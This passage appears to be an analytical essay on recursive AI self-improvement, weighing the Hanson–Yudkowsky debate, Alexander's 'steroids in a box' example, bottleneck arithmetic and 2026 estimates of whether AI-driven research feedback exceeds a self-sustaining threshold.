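He mainly argues against the idea that one small project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. He accepts that worldwide growth could become very fast. If AI improved through thousands of small discoveries in many companies, AI as a whole could improve itself even if no single system did.

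Yudkowsky replied in part by citing *g*, which he called "pretty weak evidence" that intelligence isn't divided into many small pieces. He thinks the mind has a few major systems, just as the body has one heart and not a hundred small ones. Hanson answered that abilities could correlate for other reasons, such as clever people having children together, or some resource in the brain that affects every task. He later cited Hampshire's brain scans as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task, in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). Hampshire's study is disputed, however, and *g* gives neither side much support, because Thomson showed that many small elements could produce it just as well as a single ability could. *g* also describes differences between people, and a common cause of those differences needn't be something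 a programmer could improve.

Yudkowsky has a better reply about Engelbart. Suppose a team's tools account for 5% of its performance and the team makes them 50% better. Its performance rises by only 2.5%, which may be too little for the team to find the next improvement. If the tools accounted for half of its performance, the same improvement would raise it by 25%. Engelbart's team did most of its work in their heads, which a better text editor couldn't change. But an AI that did most of the work of AI research could improve itself. On this account, the crucial question is how much of the research AI can do, and we can ask that without deciding whether intelligence is one thing.

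In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander gives another reason to doubt that every ability needs its own improvements. He says that AI developers who tried to build in expert knowledge, for example from linguistics, did worse than those who used more computing power and data. A single change therefore made AI better at many things. But Hanson had already argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough. A program also can't get more chips just by rewriting itself.

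### Steroids in a box

Alexander defends the idea of self-improvement with a deliberately mundane example. If someone puts steroids in a box with a very tight lid, anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still. In his two real examples, people became clever enough to invent writing, which let them learn more from one another, and later to add iodine to the diet, which raised IQ slightly in whole populations.

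These examples also answer the economist Bryan Caplan's objection, in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, that people with high IQs typically don't get smarter as adults. He is right about individuals, but people have raised the abilities of others, and AI developers can change a model in ways that nobody can change their own brain.

However, each of Alexander's boxes can run out. Iodine helps only people who don't get enough of it, and someone who has taken all the steroids gains nothing from opening the box again. An explosion would require each gain to make it possible to open another box. Alexander claims only that the idea of an explosion is coherent, not that one will happen, and his example is enough to show that the idea is coherent.

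The example also shows that the argument works even if the drug doesn't increase every kind of strength. Opening the lid takes a strong grip, so a drug that strengthened only the hands would work just as well, but one that strengthened only the legs wouldn't help. Similarly, AI could improve itself even if it got better only at the abilities that AI research requires.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. In the model, the condition for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or chips, depends only on the narrow capabilities. An AI could therefore meet the condition even if it were very bad at running a restaurant.

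The bundle view still matters for forecasting AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to be concentrated in areas where a computer can easily check answers, such as mathematics and software, while messier areas might lag. A strong unity view would imply improvement everywhere. We can't tell which is right from the correlations between LLMs' scores, because they don't show what would happen to other abilities if developers improved only coding.

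AI research is also a bundle of separable processes. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5. However good the AI gets, it can't more than double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also improves the other process. Hanson's many small improvements therefore don't rule out self-improvement, but any one of them could become a bottleneck if AI couldn't make it.

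### Evidence from AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already speeding up AI research. It cites a benchmark in which models try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve. This is evidence about only part of research, because reproducing someone else's results is easier than deciding what to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic result that is closer to a test of such decisions. In April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

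Progress has been uneven. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that Anthropic has trouble reviewing it all. As in the training example, the bottleneck is a process that AI doesn't speed up, in this case human review.

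The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, AI could keep making researchers more productive while people set the direction, or AI could take over its own development entirely. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path. It considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no sign of the trend flattening, though a trend can look steady until it reaches a bottleneck.

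So far, having AI write most of the code hasn't doubled the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of an earlier Anthropic report, warns that staff often misjudge such speedups in surveys. METR, which tests AI models, also says the earlier report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it.

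Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the feedback is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and work through the loop one step at a time:

1. A model that is one ECI point more capable raises research effort by some percentage, which they don't know.
2. They assume that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
3. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 of an ECI point.

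Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to gain a whole ECI point at the last step (1/0.065 ≈ 15). Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each point raised research effort by more than 15%.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole effect came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If research had become only twice as fast, the gain would be about 4% per point.

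But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have averaged 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. The second step assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models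 had grown 100-fold in six months.
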